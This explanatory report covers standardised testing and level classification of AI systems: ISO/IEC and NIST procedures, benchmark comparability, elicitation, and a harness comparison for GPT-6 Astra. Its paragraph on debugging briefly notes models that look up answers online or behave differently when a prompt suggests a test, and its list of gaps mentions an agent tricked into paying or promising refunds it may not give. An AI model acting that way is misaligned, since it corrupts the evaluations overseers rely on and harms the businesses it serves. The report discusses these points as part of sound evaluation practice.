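# Standardised Testing of AI Systems and the Classification of AI Capability into Levels

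## Tests, benchmarks, standards and levels

Standardised testing of artificial intelligence (AI) means putting different AI systems through the same written procedure, so that people who did not run the tests can compare and rely on the results. Classification by capability sorts systems into ordered levels, as car makers and regulators do for driving automation with levels 0 to 5. Standards bodies, governments, AI developers and academic researchers are now writing rules for both. Buyers want such rules to help them choose products, regulators to decide which systems need extra safeguards, and developers to show progress.

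The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement, began this kind of testing in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification, and counts hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems since then. A fingerprint matcher does one job, and its testers usually know the right answer, but a general-purpose language model can draft contracts, debug code and plan holidays, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. Testers therefore have to decide what a given test measures, and most of the field's vocabulary developed around that decision.

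### What a test result is about

For example, an online furniture shop might want software to answer customers' questions about deliveries, returns and guarantees. The shop rents a language model from a developer. The model is only the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. Customers use an AI system, which consists of the model, the shop's instructions (such as never to promise a refund above £200), a search tool that looks up the returns policy, and software that passes hard cases to staff. If the search tool fetches last year's policy, the system gives wrong answers even though the model has not changed.

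A test result therefore describes the system as it was tested. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) want evaluators to record the system's name, version and "operational context": how the testers accessed it, what settings and tools they used, and how large their computing budget was. The shop needs a result for its own system, and a developer's published score for the bare model is only a rough guide to that. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, government evaluators from ten jurisdictions agree on the need to test whole systems but have not settled how to do it.

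A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The shop's benchmark might be 500 old customer questions with agreed answers, scored by the share the assistant gets right. An evaluation is a planned collection of evidence for a stated purpose, and a benchmark may be one part of it. If the purpose is to decide whether the assistant may approve refunds without a human, the shop would probably also have staff read a few hundred conversations and then run a trial with real customers. NIST's ARIA programme takes this wider approach. Its testers examine applications built on generative AI, as NIST (2025) defines them. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the programme's metrics combine expert annotation with feedback from human testers.

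Usage varies. In *Best Practice* (2026), its guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and the whole exercise a "testing run". It warns in a footnote that others call these a "benchmark" and an "evaluation", respectively.

Two more terms, verification and validation, come from older engineering practice. Verifying a system means checking it against its written specification, which might require that an assistant reply within three seconds and never show one customer another's order. Validating it means checking that it does the job people want it for. An assistant that recites the returns policy word for word could pass every verification check and still fail validation, because customers cannot follow the legal wording and ring the call centre anyway. NIST groups test, evaluation,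 verification and validation under the abbreviation TEVV. The boundaries between the four remain loose in AI. In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for such assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and the first item on which it asked for comments was how to define and use the terms.

Suppose the assistant gets 410 of the 500 questions right. That 82% is its performance on this test. Testers can only infer its capability, which is what it can do under suitable conditions. The score may be too low because the model answered correctly in full sentences and the scoring program accepted only a single letter. It may be too high because the questions were in the model's training data. Even without such problems, the score may differ from the model's capability because 500 questions are only a sample. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, in a publication on benchmark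 statistics, separates accuracy on the fixed questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar ones, and notes that the two need different calculations.

Evaluators try to narrow the gap by elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. How much elicitation they should do depends on why they are testing. The shop wants to know how well the assistant will perform in ordinary use, while a government worried about cyberattacks wants to know the most that a determined user could get out of the same model. UK AISI lists both best-case performance and performance in expected use as legitimate targets, so the same model can properly receive two different scores.

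A test's construct is the ability or property it is meant to measure. Customer service is a broad construct that includes knowing the policy, understanding a badly spelt complaint, and recognising when to refer the customer to a human. The International Network advises evaluators to define the construct precisely before they start, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the components separately. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its users say it measures, so it depends on their claim as well as on the test. For example, a multiple-choice quiz on the returns policy has reasonable construct validity as a test of policy knowledge but very little as a test of customer service.

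External validity is the degree to which results under test conditions hold in real use. The shop's 500 questions may arrive one at a time in clean English, while actual customers spread a problem over six messages, change the subject and lose their temper. The International Network gives nearly the same example, saying that evaluators of a customer-facing application should bring the prompts, interaction style and task difficulty close to real usage. A test can do well on one kind of validity and badly on the other. If its questions exercise exactly the right skills but under conditions that no customer ever creates, the shop still won't know how well the system will handle real customers.

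### Four kinds of document that people call standards

People in the field use "standard" for at least four kinds of document, and the differences between them matter most when somebody chooses not to follow one.

Formal standards organisations produce consensus standards. For AI, the main source is a partnership of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 1* describes ISO as a non-governmental body in Geneva that draws experts from more than 170 countries and publishes voluntary standards. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, and the chair of the AI subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, describes the voting rule as "one country one vote". This process produced ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification on testing AI systems, which companies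 are not legally required to follow.

A government agency can publish a guideline on its own authority, without an international vote, though it usually invites comments on a draft first. On 30 January 2026 NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models, and gave the public until 31 March to respond. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents adoption as voluntary. Voluntary guidance may still put pressure on companies that want to sell to the government. NIST reports that its AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement.

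Frameworks published by researchers and AI laboratories have the least formal standing. Carro and colleagues call theirs descriptive. It gives evaluators a common set of headings, such as capability, task, tested system and metric, but nobody has to use them. A laboratory's framework can have more influence inside the company, for instance where it sets a capability threshold, a level of capability at which the company commits to specified safeguards or decisions. It does not bind competitors, and the company can revise it.

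A legal requirement binds everyone within its scope, with penalties for non-compliance. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act. Carro and colleagues note that several of its key provisions rely on benchmarks, and they describe the EU as the first to make evaluation of general-purpose AI a government mandate.

These categories overlap. Developers sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, but signing commits them to testing duties. According to the International Network, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, reproducibility and internal validity (roughly, that a result reflects the model and not a fault in the set-up). A consensus standard can also gain legal force. Once the European Commission formally accepts a European standard under the Act, a company that follows it is legally presumed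 to meet the corresponding requirements. A supplier therefore has to check which laws and contracts refer to a document, even if it began as voluntary.

### The main bodies and their current names

Anyone who looks these organisations up will meet several names for the same office.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 first met in April 2018. It writes general AI standards and advises the ISO and IEC committees for particular applications. ISO lists its liaisons, which cover fields including medical equipment, railways, and lifts and escalators. This arrangement rests on the assumption that some rules for AI apply to all of those fields and that specialists will have to write the rest.

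In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026), part of the US Department of Commerce, described its AI work as a joint effort of its Information Technology Laboratory and its AI centre. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of US and foreign systems among the centre's tasks, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

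The international evaluation network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and gave it its present name in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK's institute, UK AISI, had changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" earlier that year.

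The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has a formal liaison with SC 42 and publishes its own scale of AI capabilities. The Standardization Administration of China issues China's national standards, some mandatory and many only recommended, and represents the country in ISO.

### Agreeing on the test and agreeing on the name

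These bodies pursue two aims that are easily confused. One is to standardise how people carry out a test, including its tasks, settings, scoring and record-keeping. The other is to standardise what people call the result, such as "level 3", "expert" or "frontier". Progress on one need not bring progress on the other. In a report on how to judge AI standards, NIST lists "terminology and taxonomy" and TEVV methods as separate items among the urgent needs.

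The International Network's guidance is almost entirely procedure, with no named levels. It covers the choice of benchmark, prompts, trial runs, logs and the search for bugs, and leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) covers the July launch of NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a testing platform that also fixes the conditions of the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that NIST runs models on data they have not seen before, starting with models that handle both images and text. When two models take the same blind test, their scores can be compared without any agreement on what score would make a model "expert". The furniture shop would know that one assistant scored 82% and another 74%, but would still have to decide for itself whether either is good enough to handle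 refunds.

A government can also give AI systems a new name without requiring them to pass a test. On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). AI developers typically reserve the new term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order uses the existing definition of AI in US law, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers any machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It includes the shop's assistant and spam filters. NIST's website now dates the agency's "SI measurement" from the fingerprint matchers of the 1960s.

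The order may not settle what the term means. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Representative Ted Lieu, whom Giella quotes, predicted that Congress would use the term only for a frontier language model that is near or past "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu at least assumes that there is a threshold, though his statement did not include a test for meeting it.

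Joining the two aims requires an entry condition, a rule that ties the name of a class to a test result. A level scheme is an ordered set of classes with such conditions. The simplest scheme has a single dividing line, and the US government has also ordered one of this kind. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to work with companies on AI security, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Under the accompanying voluntary framework, the National Security Agency (NSA) is to test new models on a benchmark and classify some of them as "frontier" models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Participating developers may ask whether a model still in development is likely to fall into that class. The benchmark is to stay secret, which makes it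 harder for developers to train towards the test, but also means that outsiders cannot judge its construct validity and must rely on the NSA for what "frontier" means.

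## Testing procedures meant for any AI system

ISO/IEC's AI subcommittee has to write for hospitals, railways and furniture shops, and no single list of questions would suit them all, whereas the NSA can build its benchmark around the security risks it already has in mind. The subcommittee can still set out how testers should decide what to test, what order to work in and what records to keep. ISO and IEC published a procedure of this kind in November 2025, and NIST has been drafting two of its own.

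### An extension of software testing

Most of the procedure in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), known as TS 42119-2, comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on testing software of any kind. An organisation that follows TS 42119-2 must test according to the processes in 29119-2 and document its work according to 29119-3, which covers plans, reports and other test documents. TS 42119-2 is only 34 pages long and mainly covers what changes when the software contains a model.

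The processes in 29119-2 operate at three levels. The organisation adopts a testing policy for all its projects, a test manager plans and monitors the testing of one product, and testers design and run the test cases and report faults.

The team chooses which tests to run based on risk, which ISO/IEC defines as the combination of a harmful event's probability and severity. The team lists what could go wrong, estimates the probability and severity of each item, combines them into a "risk exposure" and ranks the list. It then chooses a treatment for each risk. The treatment is often a test, but the team may also accept the risk, pass it to someone else (by buying insurance, say) or prepare a contingency plan. A treatment can create a new risk. If a hospital made its X-ray software more sensitive to miss fewer patients, its doctors would have to deal with more false alarms.

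To help teams draw up the list, ISO/IEC divides an AI system into six areas: the processes for developing and running it, its functions (such as making decisions), the model, the data used to build and test the model, the inputs the system receives in use, and the outputs it passes to a wider system. The furniture shop's outdated returns policy, for example, is a fault in the inputs, so retraining the model would not fix it.

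Testers then work through a sequence of test levels, each of which examines something different. For ordinary software, these are unit testing (small pieces of code), integration testing (whether the pieces work together), system testing and acceptance testing. ISO/IEC adds two levels for AI, normally between unit and integration testing. Data quality testing examines the data developers use to build the model. Model testing examines the trained model on its own, for instance for wrong answers or bias. Not every system needs every level, but ISO/IEC calls it essential to repeat the model tests periodically once the system is in service. One reason is concept drift, in which the input data change over time and the model's performance falls.

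### Where AI strains software testing

A conventional test compares a program's output with one the tester worked out beforehand. For example, a tester checking a sales-tax calculator knows that £100 plus 20% should come to £120. Testers of AI systems often have no expected output to compare against.

Suppose a hospital has software that examines chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. Radiologists label a few thousand old images, and testers count how often the software's results match the labels. Engineers call such labels "ground truth", but ISO/IEC warns in a note to its definition that a label may not match the real world. A radiologist may mark an X-ray as normal when a CT scan an hour later shows a small collapse. If the software also reported that X-ray as normal, the test would count its answer as correct even though it missed the collapse.

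Customer service is harder still, because hundreds of differently worded replies to the same complaint could all be acceptable. In its plan for the ARIA pilot, NIST (2024) called "ground truth" evaluations irrelevant for measuring the accuracy of language models, because the models serve so many purposes. That seems more convincing for a whole conversation than for narrow questions, since the shop can easily check whether its assistant quoted the right number of days for returns. ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2025) describes another difficulty, with driving. Developers have tested self-driving cars on roads full of human drivers. As self-driving cars multiply, the traffic around each of them will behave differently, and testers may not know the right result of a test in advance.

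Software testers use metamorphic testing, which can expose faults even when nobody knows the correct output. They change an input in a way that should not affect the answer, then check that the answer stays the same. For example, slightly brightening an X-ray should not stop a system from detecting a collapsed lung, and a spelling mistake in a complaint should not change the refund. However, a system that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass.

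A second strain arises because a model acquires its behaviour from data, rather than from developers writing it line by line. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show the chest drain that doctors have inserted to treat the condition, and a model trained on them could learn to look for the drain. Unit tests would not reveal this, because there would be nothing wrong with the code. Engineers usually manage complicated software by testing the parts separately and then testing how they fit together. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on TEVV, gives several reasons why this is difficult with AI. A model's unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to work out how it will affect the software around it, and the training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey of evaluation research, finds that TEVV can provide formal guarantees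 but demands an understanding of the system that people often lack for general-purpose AI.

Many systems also produce outputs that vary randomly. A language model typically chooses each word partly by chance, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If the shop's assistant reveals another customer's order in one conversation out of 200, a tester who runs 100 independent conversations has a 61% chance (0.995 to the power of 100) of seeing no leak. The tester would need about 600 conversations to bring that chance below 5%. For this reason, NIST wants people who receive test results to understand that many findings are probabilities. It also says that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models.

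### The parts still in preparation

ISO and IEC are dealing with some of these problems in further parts of the 42119 series. Part 3 covers three ways of checking a system that complement testing: formal methods (mathematical proof); simulation, which suits self-driving cars and other machines that would be dangerous or impractical to test in every condition; and evaluation, which here includes statistical analysis and benchmarking. National bodies voted on a final draft between July and September 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. A second final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026), reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026.

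ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is about red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. It entered the preparatory stage in April 2025 as an approved work item, which means that members have agreed to the project but not yet to a text. Its methods are meant to fit the 29119 processes.

Part 8, on systems that take text prompts and generate text, would be the most useful to the shop. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* is also listed as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft. It will cover quality, including safety, and explain how to interpret and document results. Its guidance for chatbots builds on Part 7, which is also unfinished.

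### NIST's two drafts

In March 2025 NIST began writing "zero drafts", early proposals for standards. It collects comments and writes as complete a text as it can, to give the formal committees a text to work from. NIST plans to submit the draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards. If SC 42 takes up the draft, NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than any other contributor.

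The 2025 outline would provide a framework without technical detail. In it, evaluation is the broad term, and testing is evaluation by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. An evaluator can verify a system against its specification without knowing who will use it, but must know the user and the setting to validate it.

These definitions do not fit well with Part 3. NIST treats testing as a kind of evaluation, and gives scoring a system on a fixed dataset as an example of testing. ISO/IEC's July 2025 draft of Part 3 puts benchmarking under evaluation, and evaluation among methods that do "not involve testing". A supplier could therefore call a benchmark run a test under NIST's outline but not under ISO/IEC's draft. SC 42 would have to reconcile the two if it adopted NIST's proposal. That may take some time, since NIST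 still listed the TEVV document as an outline at the end of July 2026, although its other zero draft, on documentation, had become a full public draft.

NIST's other route is AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), presents it as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests". *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026), by the compliance adviser Marks, names the four stages. The shop might apply them as follows.

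1. **Articulate and organize.** The shop states the decision it faces, which is whether to let its assistant pay refunds without staff approval.
2. **Define and construct.** It works out what "safe with refunds" means in measurable terms and designs the assessment.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the assessment and collects the data.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It puts the results together and asks which conclusions they support.

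NIST describes the resulting assessment, the TEVV-Athlon, as a set of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the shop, the Blocks might be identifying the customer, applying the right policy and paying the right amount. One Event might be a day when staff pose as difficult customers, and another might be a two-week trial with real customers. A Tool might be a program that compares each payment with the order records.

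### One procedure for a hospital and a shop

Applying such a procedure to two very different systems shows how much of it is common to all AI. The hospital's X-ray software is a classifier that sorts images into "suspected collapsed lung" and "not suspected", so that radiologists read the suspicious ones first. The shop has now connected its assistant to the payment system and lets it refund up to £200, which makes it an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering. The steps in the table combine ISO/IEC's process with NIST's advice on documentation, and the details are invented. The second column is the same for both systems, but people who know the application have to fill in the other two.

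| Step | Same for both | Chest X-ray classifier | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Write down the intended use and who has a stake in it | Radiologists: set the reading order, leave the diagnosis to doctors | Shop managers: settle routine refunds, pass disputes to staff |
| Risks | Search all six areas of the system | Emergency doctors: a missed collapse in a patient lying down | Finance staff: a refund to an impostor |
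| Ranking | Combine likelihood and severity | Doctors judge the harm of a delay | Finance and privacy staff judge the harm of a loss or leak |
| Data quality | Check the data used to build the model | Radiologists review the labels and the mix of patients | The shop cannot see the data and has to question the developer |
| Expected results | Keep test cases apart from training data and record who decided the answers | Two radiologists label each image and a third settles disagreements | Staff define acceptable outcomes, and payment records show the amounts |
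| Acceptance limit | Set it before the final run | Doctors decide how many missed cases they can tolerate | Managers decide how many wrong payments they can tolerate |
| Run and record | Log versions, settings, results and what the team could not measure | Include images from every scanner in use | Repeat conversations, because replies vary |
| Repeat | Test again when conditions change | New scanner or different patients | New model version or returns policy |

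In the ranking step, teams that follow the same rule can produce scores that look comparable but are not. Suppose both teams rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The hospital gives a missed collapse 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity. The shop gives an out-of-date answer about returns 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity. Both risks score 10, although a missed collapse may kill a patient and an out-of-date answer will annoy a customer. Each team can use its scores to order its own list, but an outsider can learn very little from them.

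Designing the test cases also takes expert knowledge, even where the technique is standard. In equivalence partitioning, an ISO/IEC example, testers divide possible inputs into groups that the system should treat alike and take cases from each group. Any software tester can choose cases once the groups exist, but it takes someone who reads X-rays to know that patients lying on their backs need their own group, because the escaped air collects at the front of the chest and is harder to see. The shop's groups might be late, damaged and unwanted orders, with a separate group for made-to-measure sofas because they have different return rules.

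The data quality row is the only one where the common step partly fails. The hospital's supplier can check the labelled images it used to build its classifier, but the shop rents a general-purpose model and has no access to its training data. According to NIST, the developer understands the model but not how customers will use it, while the user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. The shop can test its own policy documents as inputs, but this will not show what the model learned in training.

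### The argument for fixing the procedure and leaving the content open

ISO/IEC and NIST have both chosen to standardise how organisations test AI systems and to let each organisation decide most of what it tests. Their reasoning, inferred from both sets of documents, has four premises.

- AI systems do such different jobs that no single set of tests would tell every owner what they need to know.
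- Methods of testing AI change faster than international committees can agree on standards.
- Planning, running and reporting a test involve much the same steps whatever the system does.
- Carrying out those steps well makes results more useful, even if every organisation tests something different.

It would follow that a standard for all AI should specify the testing steps and leave the test cases and pass marks to people who know the application.

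The hospital and the shop support the premise that AI systems do different jobs, but that premise rules out only a universal test. Two classifiers that look for the same lung condition do the same job, so a radiologists' association could write one test for both.

NIST says in its outline that the field is developing too rapidly for a specific, technical standard, and the return of Part 3 to its committee shows how slow standardisation can be. But NIST also says that some areas are relatively mature and have well-established methods. These include supervised machine learning, or training on labelled examples, which is how developers usually build X-ray classifiers. The premise about the pace of change is therefore much stronger for the shop's agent than for the hospital's software.

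The table supports the claim about common steps, except on data quality. NIST values these steps mainly because they help suppliers and buyers communicate. If both mean the same thing by verifying a system, they can discuss a product without first agreeing on terms. This is plausible, although the mismatch with Part 3 suggests that a common vocabulary is still some way off. Finding out whether teams that follow the procedure also find more faults would require comparing them with teams that do not.

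Together, the premises are a good argument against a single exam for all AI, but they don't show that test content should stay open within one field, such as chest X-rays.

### Completing the procedure without testing the right risk

Marks, who has worked on technology risk assessments for years, observes that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Questions turn into checkboxes that managers sign off.

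The chest drains show how this could happen in a conscientious team. Suppose the test set includes 100 patients with a collapsed lung, 80 of whom already have a drain. The classifier finds 78 of those 80, but only 10 of the 20 patients without one. Its total of 88 out of 100 may well be above the limit the doctors set. But doctors have already diagnosed and treated the patients with drains, and the software misses half of those who still need help. The team could have ranked its risks, separated its test data from its training data and filled in every template, and still have missed this because nobody listed drains as a risk.

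NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether a system is secure but defines security as a property of the model alone. The organisation will overlook weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure, so its findings will not reflect the security of the system.

The drafters mainly reply that a good procedure makes such omissions less likely and easier to see. ISO/IEC recommends identifying the people with a stake in the system and involving them throughout testing, and describes several ways of finding risks, including checklists and a review of the system's functions. NIST wants reports to state what the evaluators could not measure and why they made their choices. According to Marks, the TEVV-Athlon draft also recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions, and warns that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat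 it as a target (Goodhart's law). Marks adds that the framework itself could lose its value in the same way if companies turn it into another checklist.

These replies are partly convincing, since a radiologist in the group might well have thought of the drains. But ISO/IEC says only that teams "should" identify stakeholders, and ISO documents use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. A report that lists what the evaluators left out also helps only if they knew they had left it out, or if a reader knows enough to notice.

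Red teaming offers some protection here, because red teams look for failures that the planners did not expect. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats it as one part of TEVV that should accompany testing, and asks red teams to look beyond a system's immediate errors to its longer-term effects, such as changes in how people behave. At the hospital, a red team might find that radiologists have begun to put off reading any image that the software did not flag. Somebody still has to decide who is on the red team and how long they can search.

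### Conforming products may not be comparable

Another objection is that a standard without pass marks does not help a buyer choose. Two suppliers could follow the same procedure for classifiers that do the same job. One tests on patients with drains and decides that finding 85% of cases is enough. The other tests only on untreated patients and requires 95%. Both could truthfully claim to have followed the procedure, and an auditor could certify that they had, but the hospital would not learn which product is better.

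The absence of a common limit also gives suppliers an incentive to choose one they can meet. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which is about defence and other safety-critical uses, argues that without enforceable risk thresholds, people with an interest in deploying AI set the tolerances themselves, free of independent scrutiny. A supplier can do this openly by writing down a lenient limit before the test and then meeting it.

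The drafters can reply that they did not set out to rank products. NIST describes AI 200-2 as a means for organisations to assess systems against their own objectives, which a common pass mark would have to ignore. For example, a hospital where a radiologist reads every image within ten minutes can tolerate more missed flags than one where images wait overnight. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, commented on the 2025 outline in *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025). It praised NIST for not prescribing methods, but objected that the outline treated TEVV as the whole of evaluation, when benchmarking is what provides comparisons across models.

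In addition to procedures, NIST supplies test data through the July testing platform that Kelley reported on. On 24 November it followed its benchmark guidance, AI 800-2, with a request for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft is about measuring how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it.

The objection is right about what a buyer can infer from conformity, but the drafters are right that a universal pass mark would not fix this. The hospital can compare the two suppliers by testing their systems on the same set of its own past X-rays, whose labels the suppliers have not seen, and applying the same limit on untreated patients to both. It could follow the general procedure to run and record the test, but the hospital's radiologists would have to choose the images and the limit unless their profession had already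 agreed on both.

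## Making test results comparable

The hospital can compare two X-ray classifiers fairly easily, because each takes an image and returns a label. The furniture shop would find it harder to compare its current model with one from a second developer. Before either model answers a question, somebody has to write its instructions, decide how long it may reason, connect it to the returns policy and choose a way to mark free-text replies. If the old model then scores 82% and the new one 78%, any of these choices could explain the gap.

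NIST and the International Network have both published guidance on making test results comparable. NIST's benchmark guidance, AI 800-2, still appears to be a draft. It divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 builds on NIST's draft and covers elicitation in more detail.

### What evaluators have to fix and record

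Evaluators first write down why they are testing. A shop might want to know which model answers more questions correctly with its current instructions. To find out how well each model could do after a month of adjustments, it would need a different test.

"Protocol" is the International Network's term for the full set of procedures in a test, including the choice of questions, the wording of prompts and the method of scoring. It also covers settings that a buyer may never have heard of, such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Results can also depend on the company whose computers run the model. One provider may let the model read less text at a time than another does, or store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, so two customers who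 rent the same model can get materially different capabilities.

A letter of apology is harder to score than a number. Another language model often does the marking, as the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes. The network wants evaluators to give this judge detailed criteria and check its marks against human ones on a representative sample. The shop could ask two members of staff to mark 50 replies. Without that check, a judge that passed polite replies with the wrong deadline could go unnoticed, and it would favour the more polite model. Evaluators also need one rule for combining repeated attempts, since being right at least once in five tries is different from being right on average.

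For elicitation, the network recommends splitting the questions into three sets. With 500 questions, the shop might use 5 to explore the model's behaviour, 370 to try out instructions and settings, and 125 only for the final score. If the shop kept adjusting the instructions until the model got those 125 right, it would be measuring how well it had fitted the instructions to the questions. The network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

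Debugging means checking that the score reflects what the testers think it does. The network suggests starting with small trial runs, then reading the transcripts closely, especially those of failed or odd runs. A model may have refused a harmless question, found the answers online, or behaved differently because something in the prompt suggested a test. Testers should examine both models' transcripts equally closely. If they investigate only disappointing scores, they will miss the bugs that raised a score.

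Finally, the evaluators report the result with its margin of error, the model version, the provider, the settings and the version of the test code, and keep the full logs. In its draft, NIST also asks them to consider publishing the result for each question, according to Princeton University researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). This would let the shop see whether the new model lost its four points only on questions about sofas or across all topics.

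### What the network's guidance leaves out

The guidance covers automated tests that already exist. The network leaves out how to build new ones, along with several kinds of evidence that the shop would probably want:

- agentic evaluations, such as whether the assistant can complete a refund through the payment system;
- red teaming, such as whether a determined customer can trick it into paying;
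- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in some way, for example by promising a refund that it has no authority to give;
- human uplift studies, which would measure whether staff settle complaints better with the assistant than without it;
- expert assessment of specialised work, and open-world evaluations, which take place outside a closed test;
- the interpretation of results.

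Some of these gaps may close soon. The network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST is taking comments on its uplift draft until 22 February 2027. The most serious omission for comparisons is how to interpret results, because an evaluator could follow every step and still not know whether scores of 82% and 78% really differ.

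### Identical conditions or the best conditions

Suppose the shop wrote its instructions by trial and error over a year, using only the old model. The new model scores 78% with the same instructions, and 86% after a week of adjusting them. The shop can expect about 78% if it switches models tomorrow, and about 86% if it also puts some work into the instructions.

The central conflict in making tests comparable is that identical prompts and settings can understate what a model can do, but tuning them for each model makes the test conditions different. The shop's original instructions also favoured the old model, which had benefited from a year of tuning.

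The network resolves the conflict by separating how answers are marked from how they are generated. Evaluators should always mark answers with the same criteria and graders. How strictly they standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. They hold a prompt constant to find out whether it works better with one model than another, but may give each model a prompt that suits it to find out what each is capable of.

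This seems right, although generation and scoring are harder to separate than they look. A scoring program that accepts only a single letter will fail a model whose prompt did not make the format clear, so a fault in generation is recorded as a wrong answer. When testers tune, the comparison also depends on how much effort they put into each model. A developer that spends a month on its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's can score both consistently and still get the result it wants. Evaluators who follow the network's advice to document every adjustment would at least expose the unequal effort. Comparing models at their best would also require a common budget, in hours or computing costs, for tuning each one.

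### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The same conflict produced two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model tasks, keeps its working state and carries out its actions.

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI had designed for the model, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort.

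| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

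The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, were the best for each harness but came from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. Extra spending cannot explain the improvement, because the adapter runs were cheaper at every effort level.

The harness also affects what testers would conclude about reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, Astra scored more than three times as high at maximum effort as at low effort. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference, partly because scores were already close to 100%.

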